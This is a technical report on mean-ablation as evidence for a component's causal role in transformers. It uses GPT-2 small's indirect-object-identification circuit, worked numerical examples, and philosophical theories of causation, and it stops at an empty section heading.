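# Mean-ablation as evidence of a component's causal role in a neural network

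## Model components, ablation and the example used throughout

In mean-ablation, a researcher replaces the output of one part of a trained neural network with its average value and measures how the network's behaviour changes. If the network gets worse at some task, the researcher usually takes this as evidence that the part helps perform the task. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations. Most studies that use it are of transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

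### The transformer as a running sum

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John", as an English speaker would. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a vector (in this model, a list of 768 numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each position's sum starts its own running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

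Attention heads and MLP layers add to this total. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the current token and the earlier ones, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream. A head at the last token "attends to" John if it gives John's position a large weight. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of hidden values, passes each through a nonlinear function, and compresses the list back to the original length. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads.

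Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ on input x as

$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where h₀ is the starting vector and Attnₖ is the combined output of the heads in layer k. Nothing in this sum ever overwrites anything else. A later part can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

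After the last layer, the model multiplies the final total at the last position by one more matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get each token's probability of coming next.

In this report, a component is any part of a network whose output a researcher can overwrite, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a learned feature, which is a pattern or direction in the network's internal values. A component's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input. An attention head's activation changes from sentence to sentence, while its weights stay the same.

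For the sentence about the apple, the usual measure of how much an ablation worsens the model is the logit difference, here the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". It equals the logarithm of the odds between the two names, so a difference of 3.5 means the model gives "John" about 33 times the probability of "Mary" (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). It is still a common measure in studies of this kind, according to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026). But it ignores every other word, so it would stay the same if an ablation made "the" the most likely continuation and left the gap between the two names unchanged.

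Loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a language model, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "John" and the model gives it a probability of 49%, the loss at that point is −ln 0.49, or about 0.71. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses a variant that compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's instead of with the correct answer. This variant suits a researcher who wants to know how far an ablation moves the model from its original behavior, including its mistakes.

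### Why researchers intervene

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that alter it. Observing is easier. A researcher can record which tokens a head attends to, or train a probe, a small classifier that takes a component's activation and predicts some property of the input, such as which of two names is the indirect object. An accurate probe shows that the activation contains this information, but the rest of the network may not use it.

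Makelov and colleagues describe a toy network that takes one number x, computes three hidden values using the weights (1, 0, 1), and combines them into an output using the weights (0, 2, 1). The hidden values are therefore x, 0 and x, and the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, so the network copies its input.

Now look at the first hidden unit. Its activation equals the correct answer on every input, so a probe on it would score perfectly. But its outgoing weight is zero. Set it to its average, to zero or to a million and the output remains x. The third unit has exactly the same activations as the first, so no amount of watching the two can tell them apart. Overwriting them can: put the third unit's average in its place, and the output freezes at the average of x whatever the input was. (The second unit is odd in a different way. It is always zero, so neither zero-ablation nor mean-ablation changes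 anything, and yet its outgoing weight is 2 and any other value would shift the output.)

A trained network has plenty of room for units like the first. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values and then compresses them to 768 with a single matrix, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions cannot affect anything downstream. Makelov and colleagues took a direction in one of these layers, isolated the part that the matrix discards, and swapped that part between sentences in which the two names came in opposite orders. This changed the logit difference by 0%.

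Larger networks show the same gap between what a probe can recover and what the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count very well from the positions where the objects were, but replacing the activations at those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered little, yet replacing the activations flipped the answer. Probe results can therefore understate or overstate a component's role in a task.

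*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found something similar in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, using a probe that separates true statements from false ones. It broke the probe down into learned features and ablated them in equally sized groups. Ablating features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's behaviour flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The direction of the probe's weights alone did not identify the features the model was using.

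### What to write in place of an activation

To ablate a component, the researcher runs the model on a sentence up to that component, overwrites the component's activation, and lets the rest of the model run as usual on the altered stream. The ablation effect is the difference between the intact model's score and the ablated model's score, averaged over many sentences.

What is less simple is the overwriting. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. One cannot just take a head out and leave a blank, because the later layers will do arithmetic on whatever is in the stream. Something has to go in, and researchers have settled on a handful of options:

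- Zero-ablation replaces the activation with zero.
- Mean-ablation replaces it with the component's average activation over a chosen set of inputs, the reference distribution.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual replacement, the usual form of activation patching, replaces it with the component's activation on an input chosen to match the original except in the detail under study.
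- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed, replaces it with whichever constant harms the model least.

An early form of ablation replaced a component's output with zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits this method to Michel, Levy and Neubig, who in 2019 zeroed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little. The objection to the method is that zero is an arbitrary value for the network. A head whose output always stays near some large vector may never produce anything close to zero in normal operation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the mean over zero for this reason, but only as "slightly more principled".

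They prefer counterfactual inputs, which test something narrower. Suppose the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". A component's activation may carry the fact that the text is English, that it states a location, or that the landmark is the Colosseum, and an ablation will reduce the model's performance if any of these matters to the output. Replacing the activation with the one from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Because the replacement still carries information about the original prompt, Li and Janson call this a partial ablation. They reserve "total" for methods, such as zero, mean and resample ablation, in which the replacement value is independent of the current input.

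Papers use the term "resample ablation" in different ways, which causes confusion. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for replacement from a matched counterfactual input, and Heimersheim and Nanda list it as another name for activation patching. In this report, it always means replacement from a randomly drawn input. A result obtained with one of these replacements may not hold for another.

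### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The sentence about the apple is an example of indirect object identification (IOI). An opening clause introduces two people, a second clause repeats one of them as the giver of something, and the model has to complete the sentence with the other name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small does this task. In their example John gives Mary a drink; the apple version is Li and Janson's. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Over more than 100,000 of these sentences, the model ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

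A person could solve the task in three steps: list the names so far (Mary, John, Mary), cross out any that appear twice, and say the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 heads follow a similar procedure. They sorted these heads into seven types and called the whole a circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections that performs a given task. In the table, the first number in a head's label is its layer and the second is its position within that layer, both counted from zero.

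| Type | Heads | Proposed job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word "and" as the token that follows the first "Mary" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "Mary", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, through the "and" that the previous token heads marked |
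| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, turn the name mover heads' attention away from "Mary" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "John" and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over the copying if someone ablates the name mover heads |

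The right-hand column lists hypotheses, most of which came from methods other than mean-ablation. Wang and colleagues traced the heads mainly by path patching, a kind of activation patching in which the replaced activation reaches only selected later components, and they guessed each head's role from its attention pattern and output. They used mean-ablation to switch off groups of heads, which revealed the backup heads, and to test the circuit as a whole. Some of the hypotheses are also better supported than others. The researchers checked directly that the name mover heads' weights copy names, but for the duplicate token and induction heads they listed further checks that they wanted to run and skipped for lack of time.

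GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models in 2022, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged. In late 2026, researchers study it as a test case rather than for its abilities. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) still uses the IOI task and templates of the same form. Because so many researchers have analyzed GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, we can compare the results of different ablations on the same heads.

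Suppose a researcher mean-ablates head 9.9, one of the three name mover heads, and the average logit difference falls. It seems safe to conclude that overwriting this head's output with the average made the model worse on these sentences. The fall alone doesn't establish the much stronger claim that head 9.9 copies the indirect object to the output. The logit difference might also fall if the head passed along an intermediate signal that a later head needed, or if the average vector was unusual input for the later layers and disrupted their computation. A small fall wouldn't rule out the head's involvement either, because backup heads may compensate. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) concludes that ablating a head is "not self-certifying evidence of a specific causal role".

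## What mean-ablation does to a component

A mean-ablated head still writes to the residual stream, but it writes the same vector for every sentence. How to interpret a drop in performance from ablating head 9.9 therefore depends on what that vector contains and how later layers process it.

### The procedure

A mean-ablation takes five steps:

1. Choose a reference distribution.
2. Run the intact model on a sample of inputs from it and record the component's activation at each token position.
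3. Average the recorded activations, either separately for each position or over all positions together.
4. Run the model on the test inputs with the average in place of the component's activation.
5. Compare the score with the intact model's.

The third step leaves more room for choice than it seems to. In their experiments on GPT-2 small, Li and Janson averaged activations over 20,000 samples, separately at each position. But IOI prompts differ in length, and only the longest one reaches the last position. The average there would be that prompt's own activation, so replacing the activation with the average would remove nothing. They therefore took a single average over all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards. Wang and colleagues averaged within each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, and they wanted to preserve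 grammatical information.

Whether to pool positions when averaging matters most when a component carries positional information. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) discuss a tiny transformer whose weights encode a known program that outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are x's. The model uses one of its internal connections only to determine each token's position. Because positions are the same in every input, resampling that connection from another input does no harm, while zeroing it destroys the information. By the same reasoning, replacing its value with a per-position average would leave the connection working, but an average over all positions would destroy the information.

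### The constant part and the varying part

Write a(x) for the component's activation on input x, and m for its average over the reference distribution. Then

$$a(x) = m + \left(a(x) - m\right)$$

and mean-ablation deletes the term in brackets. Anything the component does identically on every reference input is in m, and stays. Anything that differs from input to input is in the brackets, and goes.

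A name mover head might write a vector that favours "John" on one sentence and "Sarah" on another. Wang and colleagues point out that averaging these vectors removes the information about which name the head is outputting but keeps the information that it is outputting a name. The mean-ablated head might therefore still make names in general more likely than verbs.

Because components only add to the stream, mean-ablating a head is equivalent to deleting it and adding m to the stream as a fixed bias. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, used this method to shrink GPT-2 small, replacing the 196,608 weights of each removed head with a single average vector. Zero-ablation deletes the head without adding m, so the two operations differ only by m. They are nearly the same in models whose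 average activations are close to zero, as they were in most of the models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025).

### When the output is linear in the component

Suppose the model has to choose between two answers, A and B, and let L(x) be the logit of A minus the logit of B. The component adds w·a(x) to L(x), where w is a fixed list of weights, and the rest of the model adds some amount that does not depend on the component. Let y be +1 on inputs where A is right and −1 where B is right. Then y·L(x) is the margin, the lead of the right answer over the wrong one. (The logit difference in the IOI studies is a margin in this sense.)

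Now replace a(x) with any constant c. On each input the margin falls by y·w·(a(x) − c). Averaging over the test inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, w\cdot(a(x)-c)\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(y,\, w\cdot a) + \mathbb{E}[y]\; w\cdot(m-c)$$

where m is the component's average over those same test inputs. If c = m, the second term disappears. In a linear setting, then, the average margin lost to mean-ablation is the covariance between the right answer and the component's contribution. It is large when the component pushes towards A on A-inputs and away from A, or less strongly towards it, on B-inputs. It is negative when the component tends to push the wrong way, as the negative name mover heads do, and ablating such a component raises the margin.

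The second term also disappears for every c if A and B are right equally often, because the average of y is then zero. On a balanced test set, mean-ablation, zero-ablation and ablation with any other constant therefore reduce the average margin by the same amount, so a researcher who reports only that number cannot tell them apart. The IOI sentences are similar because Wang and colleagues drew the names at random. Each name is the right answer about as often as the wrong one, so any boost a constant vector gives directly to a name's logit cancels out over the test set.

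The choice of constant matters more if the researcher wants to know how far the ablated output strays from the intact one. Under squared error the effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w\cdot a(x) - w\cdot c\right)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(w\cdot a) + \left(w\cdot(m-c)\right)^2$$

The second term is never negative and is zero at c = m, so no constant does better than the mean. At c = m, only the variance of the component's contribution remains. Li and Janson give this as one motivation for mean-ablation, provided the rest of the model is linear in the component.

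A component that adds +1 or −1 to L(x) effectively at random, with equal probability, has a variance of 1 but a covariance of zero. Mean-ablating it changes the output on every input but leaves the average margin unchanged.

Researchers estimate m from a sample, which adds random error. If the sample has n inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs, the expected squared error is Var(w·a)·(1 + 1/n). The measured effect is therefore about 14% too large with seven inputs and 1% too large with a hundred. Miller and colleagues report that the original IOI study used around seven examples per template. They found that the IOI circuit's score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages.

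### A worked example

Suppose half the prompts are A-prompts and half are B-prompts. A component adds 3 to L(x) on A-prompts and 1 on B-prompts, and the rest of the model always adds −2. The component always pushes towards A, but more strongly when A is right, and the −2 corrects for this bias. In the intact model, L(x) is +1 on A-prompts and −1 on B-prompts, so the model gets every prompt right.

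The loss is the standard cross-entropy against the correct answer. With two possible answers, it equals ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

| Run | Component adds (A, B) | L(x) (A, B) | Loss (A, B) | Average loss | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3, 1 | 1, −1 | 0.313, 0.313 | 0.313 | 1 |
| Mean-ablated | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.693, 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Zero-ablated | 0, 0 | −2, −2 | 2.127, 0.127 | 1.127 | 0 |

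Mean-ablation removes the variation that the model uses to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The model then gives each answer a probability of one half, which raises the loss by 0.380 to ln 2, or 0.693.

Zero-ablation also removes the variation, along with the constant 2 that had been offsetting the −2. The model now gives B a probability of 88% on every prompt. It does better than the intact model on B-prompts and far worse on A-prompts. Because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, the average loss rises by another 0.434. The average margin doesn't reflect any of this, because the −2 on half of the prompts cancels the +2 on the other half.

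The model needs the 2 that the component supplies, but a fixed bias could supply it just as well. A researcher who wants to know what the component contributes about the input should therefore leave the extra 0.434 out of its importance. Using zero-ablation here would overstate that contribution by a factor of more than two.

The mean is the best constant for cross-entropy in this example only because the prompts are balanced. If three quarters of them were A-prompts, the component's average would be 2.5 and mean-ablation would give a loss of 0.599. A constant of about 3.1 would lower the loss to 0.562, because the model would then give A a probability of about three quarters, matching how often A is right. So even in a linear model, the mean is guaranteed to be the best constant only under squared error.

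### When later layers do more than add

In a transformer, most of a component's output passes through later attention heads and MLP layers before it reaches the model's output. Li and Janson note that the component's mean activation can then be an arbitrarily poor substitute for its actual activation. Mean-ablation can show a large effect for a component that carries no information about the input, or no effect for one that the model needs.

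The first kind of error can occur when a component's activation a is always +1 or −1, equally often, and a later layer reads only its size, |a|. (An MLP can compute |a| with two hidden units, one that passes on a when a is positive and one that passes on −a when −a is positive.) Suppose the layer adds 2|a| to L(x). Since |a| is always 1, it adds the same amount on every prompt, and all the information about the right answer comes from the rest of the model, which adds −1 on A-prompts and −3 on B-prompts. The intact model again ends up at +1 and −1, with a loss of 0.313.

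The mean of the activation is 0, a value the component never produces. Mean-ablation therefore sets |a| to 0, L(x) becomes −1 and −3, and the model answers B every time. The loss rises to 0.681. In the previous example, where the component carried everything the model had to go on, it rose to 0.693. Going by the loss alone, a researcher would judge the two components about equally important. Freezing the second one at +1, or at −1, would have cost nothing. (Li and Janson call damage from a misleading replacement spoofing, as opposed to the deletion of information.)

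Transformers contain something like this artificial example. GPT-2 small rescales the residual stream according to its overall size before each layer. When a head's outputs point in different directions, their average is shorter than a typical output, so mean-ablating the head can shrink the stream. The rescaling then magnifies everything else in it.

The opposite error, in which mean-ablation shows no effect for a component that matters, can occur even in a simple case. If the component in the worked example had added 2 on every prompt, its mean would also have been 2, and mean-ablation would have changed nothing. Yet removing the component would have left the model with an uncorrected bias of −2.

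Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found a component of roughly this kind in a trained network. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which makes individual computations easier to trace. They worked out how one of these models closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer labels the opening quote and records whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer then uses the label to find the quote and copies its type to the last token.

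To find the opening quote, the head uses a query, which is a set of numbers computed at the current position, and a key, which is another set computed at each earlier position. The larger their product, the more attention the earlier position gets. In this head, one channel (a single number in each set) directs attention to the opening quote. The key is high at the opening quote. The query at the last token is positive and practically the same on every input, so it contains no information about the string. But if the query were zero, the product would be zero too, and the channel would give the opening quote no extra attention.

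Gao and colleagues measured how both replacements affected loss over the model's whole training distribution. Fixing the query at a constant value raised the loss by 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Setting it to zero raised the loss by 1.47 × 10⁻⁴, between five and six times as much. Both increases are tiny, presumably because few tokens in a Python file close a string. They call the replacement a constant without saying it was the mean, but because the channel barely varies, its mean cannot be far from any constant that works this well.

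A researcher who mean-ablated this channel would see almost no effect. If the hypothesis was that the query informs the head about the input, the result counts against it, and rightly. If the hypothesis was that the head needs the query in order to work, the same result would mislead. (A small effect can also arise because another component supplies the same information.)

### Choosing the reference distribution

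"Constant" here means constant across the reference distribution, which the researcher chooses. Choosing a different distribution changes what the ablation removes.

The duplicate token heads are the clearest example. In simplified form, they write a single number at the second "Mary", which is 1 if the name has occurred before and 0 if it has not. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the mean over IOI sentences is 1. Mean-ablation therefore replaces a 1 with a 1, and the heads look useless even though the task depends on noticing the repeat.

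For this reason Wang and colleagues took their averages from a second set of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Sarah gave the apple to", which follow the same templates but use three unrelated names. No name occurs twice in these sentences, so the average of the simplified signal is 0, and the ablation does remove the information that a name is a repeat. But the heads would also write 0 if there really were no repeat, so the ablation arguably gives the later heads a wrong signal rather than no signal.

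Gao and colleagues averaged over their models' entire training distribution. For GPT-2 small, the equivalent would be general text, in which names are sometimes repeated but usually absent. The signal's average would fall between 0 and 1. A name mover head's average would also change, and would mostly lose the tendency to output names, because the next word in most of the text is not a name.

| Average taken over | What a frozen component can still carry | What it loses |
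|---|---|---|
| IOI sentences, by template | The grammar of the template, that a name comes next, that one name is a repeat | Which names appear, and in which order |
| The same templates with three different names | The grammar of the template, that a name comes next | Which names appear, and that one is a repeat |
| General text | Whatever the component writes on text of all kinds | Nearly everything specific to these sentences |

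Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. They advise using zero-ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean-ablation if that mechanism is taken as given. The advice on mean-ablation assumes an average over IOI-like sentences. With an average over general text, mean-ablation would also remove most of that mechanism's effect, so it would test something closer to what zero-ablation tests.

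When c in the squared-error formula from the linear case is the reference average, the effect is the variance within the task plus the squared gap between the task's average and the reference average. The gap is zero when the reference is the task's own prompts. The further the reference average is from the task's average, the more of the component's constant behaviour on the task counts towards the effect.

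In practice, the choice of sentences used to compute the average matters more in some cases than in others. Li and Janson mean-ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers one at a time on the IOI task, once with averages from IOI sentences and once with averages from sentences with randomised names. Loss increased by a mean of 0.0405 with the IOI averages and 0.0412 with the randomised-name averages, so the choice hardly mattered for the typical component. It could still matter a good deal for the few heads that detect the repeated name, because a mean over 156 components would hide a difference in so few.

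Some studies use different references for different questions. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. Early in training, these models score the repeated name above the correct one. The researchers suspected that a group of heads that write the repeated name was responsible, and wanted to cancel what those heads did on a given prompt. They replaced the heads' output with its average over many prompts that had no repeated name and used different names and templates from the test prompts. Output taken from a single other prompt would have carried that prompt's name, which could itself have caused an improvement. With the average, the logit difference improved in all four models tested, by 0.18 to 0.80.

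In the fully trained models, they looked for the single head that did most to suppress the repeated name. They averaged each head's output over the prompts and token positions in each group of templates. Replacing the top head's output with this average in the 160-million-parameter model lowered the logit difference by 2.66. The head acts at the last position, but the average covers all positions, so the ablation also removes any effect the head has at the last position that is the same in every sentence.

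*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also uses a different average for each test. To test how well models learn a task from examples in the prompt, it replaces a head's output at the last token with the average at that token over 29 tasks. This removes information about which task the examples illustrate but keeps whatever the ends of such prompts have in common. To measure the loss on 10,000 web documents, it replaces the head's output at every position with an average over natural text.

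The size of the reference distribution does not indicate what information the ablation removes. Gao and colleagues compared mean-ablation with activation patching between matched pairs of prompts. In one task, the model must determine whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching therefore leaves the name in place and misses the part of the circuit that copies it to the last token. Averaging over general code removes the name, and the circuits they found with this method included that part.

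A reference distribution can also favour one side of the contrast under study. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* tested models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, but took its averages from the grammatical sentences only, to give each ablated unit the value it typically has when the grammar is correct. If a unit's activation differs between correct and incorrect sentences, this ablation removes the difference by setting the unit to its average for correct sentences in both cases. Averaging over both halves of the pairs would have set the unit to a value between its correct and incorrect averages.

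## What a claim of causal role requires

Suppose a researcher has chosen a reference distribution, mean-ablated head 9.9 and seen the logit difference fall. The write-up could then make any of these claims:

- Replacing head 9.9's output with its average lowers the logit difference on these sentences.
- Head 9.9 helps GPT-2 small complete these sentences.
- Head 9.9 copies the indirect object's name to the output.

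The intervention claim, the contribution claim and the role claim are easy to confuse because the same experiment seems to support all three. The intervention claim describes the network after the researcher has altered it, while the contribution claim describes the original network. The role claim also specifies what the head does in the original network.

Mean-ablation establishes the intervention claim outright, leaving aside sampling error and bugs. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, call the measured quantity an indirect effect. For mean-ablation it is

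$$\mathbb{E}\left[s(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[s(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a := m))\right]$$

where s is the score, a is the component's activation and m is its average. The "do" marks that the researcher forced the activation to that value instead of waiting for the network to produce it. A different replacement value gives a different quantity, so the intervention claim has to say which one the researcher used.

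Getting from there to the contribution claim takes some assumptions:

1. Later layers handle the average as they would an ordinary activation, so the drop reflects what the average lacks and not a malfunction that it sets off.
2. The rest of the network does not reorganise. Later heads read a changed stream, but they neither make up for the loss nor add interference of their own.
3. The score tracks the behaviour. A fall in the logit difference, for instance, has to mean that the model is worse at picking the right name.
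4. The test sentences fairly represent the behaviour the claim is about.

When these conditions roughly hold, a drop in the score is good evidence that the head contributes. But the drop is at most consistent with the claim about the head's role, because mean-ablation removes everything in the head's output that varies between inputs, and the score cannot show which part of what was removed caused the drop.

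### The case for ablation

If removing a head makes performance worse, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, "that head must have been contributing causally".

The intact run and the ablated run use the same weights and the same sentence, and the researcher changes only the head's output. A hidden common cause therefore can't produce the drop in performance, as it might in an observational study comparing smokers with non-smokers. Medical researchers need randomisation and a large sample to approach this degree of control.

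The same paper points to practical successes. Basile and colleagues (2025) suppressed 32 heads they had identified as related to toxicity, and toxic outputs fell by 34–51%, substantially more than when they suppressed random heads. Their method rescales a head's contribution instead of replacing it with its mean, so the result supports intervening on heads in general more than it supports mean-ablation. This use also requires only the intervention claim, because someone who wants fewer toxic outputs needs to know that suppressing these heads reduces them, not what the heads were doing before.

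The word "must" is too strong, though. In the earlier example, a component's activation a is always +1 or −1, and the next layer depends only on |a|. Suppose that layer now adds 2|a| − 2 to the output. In normal operation |a| is always 1, so the layer adds zero whichever value the component takes. The rest of the model contributes +1 on A-prompts and −1 on B-prompts, which is the right answer on every prompt.

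Its average, however, is 0. Mean-ablation makes the layer add −2, the model outputs B every time, and the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.681. Removing the component hurts performance even though the component does not help the model distinguish the prompts.

To say that the component contributed by keeping |a| at 1 means only that the network does worse when someone sets the component to a value it never takes, which is the intervention claim again. *Interpreting Transformers* partly concedes this in its discussion of limitations, where it says that failures after an ablation may reflect artificial states of the model. It also notes that a single head can serve several functions, in which case ablation shows that the head matters but not which function it matters for.

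### Rival explanations of a drop and of a null result

If ablating head 9.9 lowers the score, at least four things could be going on, and more than one may be true at once.

| Explanation | What happens in the ablated network | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural replacement value | Later layers receive a vector unlike any they normally get, and misfire | Other replacements, such as the head's output on another real sentence, do much less harm |
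| General damage | The model gets worse at language as a whole | Unrelated text suffers about as much as the IOI sentences |
| Loss of a supporting condition | Some other component does the copying but can't do it properly without this head | Holding that other component at its intact output removes most of the harm |
| Loss of the stated job | The head was copying the name, and the copying stops | Putting in the head's output from a sentence about Sarah pushes the model towards "Sarah" |

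The possibility that a component only provides a supporting condition is usually the hardest to exclude, because ablating the component does harm performance, and the harm may be confined to the task. Mean-ablation leaves constant supporting conditions in place, but not those that vary from sentence to sentence. For example, ablating the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers' attention away from "Mary", should hurt the task, even though these heads do not copy "John" to the output.

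A score that doesn't move has even more possible explanations:

- The head plays no part in the task.
- Another component holds the same information, or takes over when the head's signal disappears (self-repair).
- Many components each carry a small share. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, give this as a reason why a null ablation effect does not show that the network lacks the structure in question.
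- The head does the same thing on every reference input, so its contribution survives in the average.
- The head helps on some sentences and does equal harm on others.
- The score misses the change. Accuracy can stay at 99% while the logit difference halves.
- The test set is too small for the effect to stand out from the noise.

GPT-2 small may use head 9.9 even if mean-ablating that head has no effect.

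### What philosophers require of a cause

David Lewis wrote in 1973 that "we think of a cause as something that makes a difference." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the theory he built on this idea. If events A and B both happened, B causally depends on A if B would not have happened without A. A is a cause of B if a chain of such dependences leads from A to B.

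Ablating a head to see whether the behaviour disappears tests Lewis's condition only once we specify what "without the head" means. Lewis considered the possible world most similar to ours in which the cause does not occur. A transformer comes with no such ranking of alternatives, so the researcher must choose a replacement for the head's usual output, such as zero, its average or its activation on another sentence. This choice plays the role that similarity plays in Lewis's theory.

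Backups are also a problem for the theory. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him. B would have shot if she hadn't, but holds his fire when he sees her pull the trigger. The dictator would have died either way, so his death does not depend on A's shot, even though her shot caused it. Philosophers call this preemption. GPT-2 small's backup name mover heads are roughly like B, so a researcher who ablates the name movers and sees only a small drop should not conclude that the name movers did not contribute.

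Lewis dealt with the assassins by looking at the steps between A's shot and the death. Once A's bullet is in the air, B has already stood down, so the death does depend on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A. The nearest equivalent in a network is to ablate the name movers while holding the backup heads at the outputs they gave in the intact run.

An effect doesn't always depend on its cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any stage, even though her rock caused it. In cases of overdetermination, such as when two assassins both fire and both bullets kill, Lewis thought people had no clear judgement about the cause, which made these cases a poor test for any theory. If two heads write the same signal and a later layer needs only one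 copy, there may likewise be no point in asking which head is the real cause. The researcher can report the effect of ablating each head alone and of ablating both together.

In 2000 Lewis revised the theory to define causation in terms of influence. One event influences another if changing when and how the first occurs changes when and how the second occurs. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have broken differently, but a lighter rock from Billy would have changed nothing. For a network, this suggests that putting a range of activations into the head and checking whether the output changes with them is more informative than deleting the head.

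Critics objected that the revised theory counts too many things as causes. A man poisoned just after eating dies more slowly than he would have on an empty stomach, so his dinner influences his death, but few people would say the dinner caused it. This worry is greater for a transformer, since almost any head can shift the logits a little. Without a minimum effect size, most of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small might count as causes of the answer "John".

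James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) approaches causes through experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, older theories of this kind relied on the idea of a free action, but such theories can be stated more adequately in terms of interventions. For Woodward, an intervention on X with respect to Y must change X, cut X off from its usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be independent of anything that causes Y by another route. People call an intervention that meets these conditions surgical.

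Let X be head 9.9's whole output vector and Y the logit difference. Mean-ablation then meets Woodward's conditions about as well as any experiment could. But the role claim concerns only one thing that the vector carries, namely which name to output. Overwriting the vector also changes its length and whatever else it encodes, and each of those can reach the logits by a route that has nothing to do with the name. The same ablation is therefore surgical with respect to the vector and clumsy with respect to the name. (Philosophers call clumsy interventions of this sort fat-handed.)

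Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) calls for experiments in two directions to show that a part belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour and doesn't merely affect it. Ablation tests whether changing the part changes the behaviour, but Craver also wants evidence that getting the system to perform the behaviour changes what the part does.

Each half of the requirement rules out components that the other would accept. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the hidden unit with no outgoing weight follows the input perfectly, but overwriting it does nothing. Zeroing the query channel that Gao and colleagues studied does harm, but the channel's value is practically the same whatever the model is working on. A head does well on both halves if ablating it lowers the score and it attends to the indirect object when the model has an IOI sentence to complete, which makes it a good candidate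 for part of the mechanism. However, the S-inhibition heads are also good candidates by this standard, and they perform a different function.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

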